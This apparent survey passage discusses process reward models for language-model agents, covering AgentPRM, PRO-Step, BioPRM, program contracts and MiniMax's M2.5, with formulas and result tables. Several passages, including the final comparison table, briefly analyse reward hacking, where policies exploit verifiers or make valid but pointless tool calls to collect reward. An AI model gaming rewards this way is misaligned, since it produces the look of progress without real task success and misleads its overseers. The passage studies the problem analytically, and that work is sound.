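An agent is a language model that acts through tools over many turns, for example by clicking links or running code. An action is a more natural unit to score than a line of reasoning, since the environment responds to each action. But it is often unclear whether an action was right. An agent that opens the wrong page can go back, and one that leaves a page to log in may be doing what the task requires.

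For this reason, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, gave up on correctness and trained a PRM to predict each action's value, which they call its promise. They added a second term to the loss for progress, the change in value from one action to the next:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(M_t - \hat{Q}_t\big)^2 + \beta\big[(M_t - M_{t-1}) - (\hat{Q}_t - \hat{Q}_{t-1})\big]^2$$

M is the PRM's prediction and Q̂ is the estimated value used as the label. A PRM that predicted every value perfectly would also get progress right, so the second term matters only for an imperfect one. Suppose two successive actions have values of 0.5 and 0.6. Predictions of 0.6 and 0.7 are each off by 0.1, and so are predictions of 0.6 and 0.5. The first term is the same for both pairs, but the second term penalises only the second pair, because it makes a helpful action look harmful.

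Xi and colleagues estimated the labels without sampling extra completions. They used 16 attempts per task and combined the PRM's own predictions for later actions with the final result, much as PPO does, using λ = 0.95. This value of λ worked badly in DeepSeek's mathematics experiment, but these tasks have at most 20 actions, so the final reward keeps a weight of at least 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36.

The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent. At each turn, the search kept eight candidates and tried eight continuations of each:

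| Scorer | WebShop (online shopping) | BabyAI (grid world) | TextCraft (crafting items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORM | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Value model | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

The gains are large on two benchmarks and negligible on the third, and each test set has only 90 to 100 tasks. On WebShop, a PRM trained with Monte Carlo labels scored 70.5 in the same search, and its labels took 1.9 times as many tokens to produce. Xi and colleagues also used the scores to train agents with PPO and found learning more stable than with other reward models. They don't describe a comparison with the environment's own outcome reward, which would be the more important test.

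### Checking evidence as well as logic

In some agent tasks, however, correctness can be judged. In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) trained models to answer questions that require several Wikipedia searches. An agent can retrieve the wrong document and still answer correctly by chance, so they wanted labels that don't depend on the answer.

A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model labelled every step of 31,728 attempts, judging whether the logic was valid and whether the retrieved documents supported it. It also labelled the steps after an error, because an agent can recover with a better search query. An 8-billion-parameter generative verifier learned from these labels. The verifier then guided a tree search that produced pairs of better and worse next steps for training the policy. Because the set of pairs was fixed, the policy had less opportunity to exploit the verifier than in ongoing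 reinforcement learning.

| Method | Exact matches, average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Search-R1, trained on outcomes | 32.0% |
| PRO-Step without the PRM | 32.7% |
| StepSearch, trained on step rewards | 33.2% |
| PRO-Step | 34.5% |

The PRM accounts for 1.8 points of PRO-Step's 2.5-point lead over Search-R1. Most of that lead comes from one benchmark, 2WikiMultiHopQA, where PRO-Step scored 44.1% and Search-R1 scored 34.9%. Search-R1 was slightly ahead on two others. PRO-Step used 5,000 training questions and Search-R1 used about 170,000, but these counts leave out the work of labelling and tree search.

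Step checks are also useful when errors must be caught before the outcome is known. In *BioPRM*, Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find faulty steps in laboratory protocols before anyone carries them out. Its F1 for wrong steps was 76.9, compared with 57.7 for the best general model they tested. However, they created the errors in both the training and test data by altering sound protocols, which favours the trained model.

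### Checking actions by program

A program can check some actions directly. For example, it can check whether a tool call has the required arguments, or whether a plan puts each task after the ones it depends on. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Bhat (2026) calls such checks contracts and builds a system around them as an alternative to PRMs.

Bhat's method leaves the base model unchanged and searches for a program made from ten kinds of operation, some of which use small language models. Every operation has a contract for its output. If the result is wrong, the method works backwards from the required output to find what each earlier stage should have produced. On programming and customer-service tasks, models with about 30 billion parameters scored 27.8 points higher on average with this method than with reinforcement learning on a matched budget. When random sampling replaced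 the guided search, the median program's score fell from 65.6% to 17.5%.

These results show that checks on intermediate outputs can guide a search for a good program, but not what would happen if a policy were rewarded for passing each check. The policy could collect rewards by making valid but pointless tool calls, as other policies did by writing trivial reasoning steps.

Most contracts also cover only part of what matters. A flight booking for the wrong date still passes a format check if the date is valid. Bhat separates checks that guarantee a property from those that only catch certain faults, and excludes tasks such as summarisation, where quality is a matter of judgement.

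| Source of feedback | Signal | Main cost | Openness to reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger teacher | a score for every token | training the teacher, then one pass per solution | low, but the student copies the teacher's errors |
| Same model with extra information | a score for every token | one more pass per solution | hidden information can leak into the writing |
| Agent PRM | predicted value or judged validity of each action | labels, and new ones as the policy changes | high if the policy trains on a fixed PRM |
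| Programmatic checks | pass or fail for each action | writing the checks | limited to what the checks leave out |

### Process rewards at MiniMax

The Chinese company MiniMax used process rewards to train its agent model M2.5, released in February 2026. According to the model-hosting company Baseten, MiniMax added them to improve credit assignment in long tasks. MiniMax's *Forge* describes training with contexts of up to 200,000 tokens, across more than 100,000 agent designs and environments. It reports that rewards kept improving at that scale and credits a "composite reward design" together with the company's training algorithm and infrastructure. M2.5 is therefore evidence that a large developer found process rewards practical for agents, but it does not show how much they contributed.
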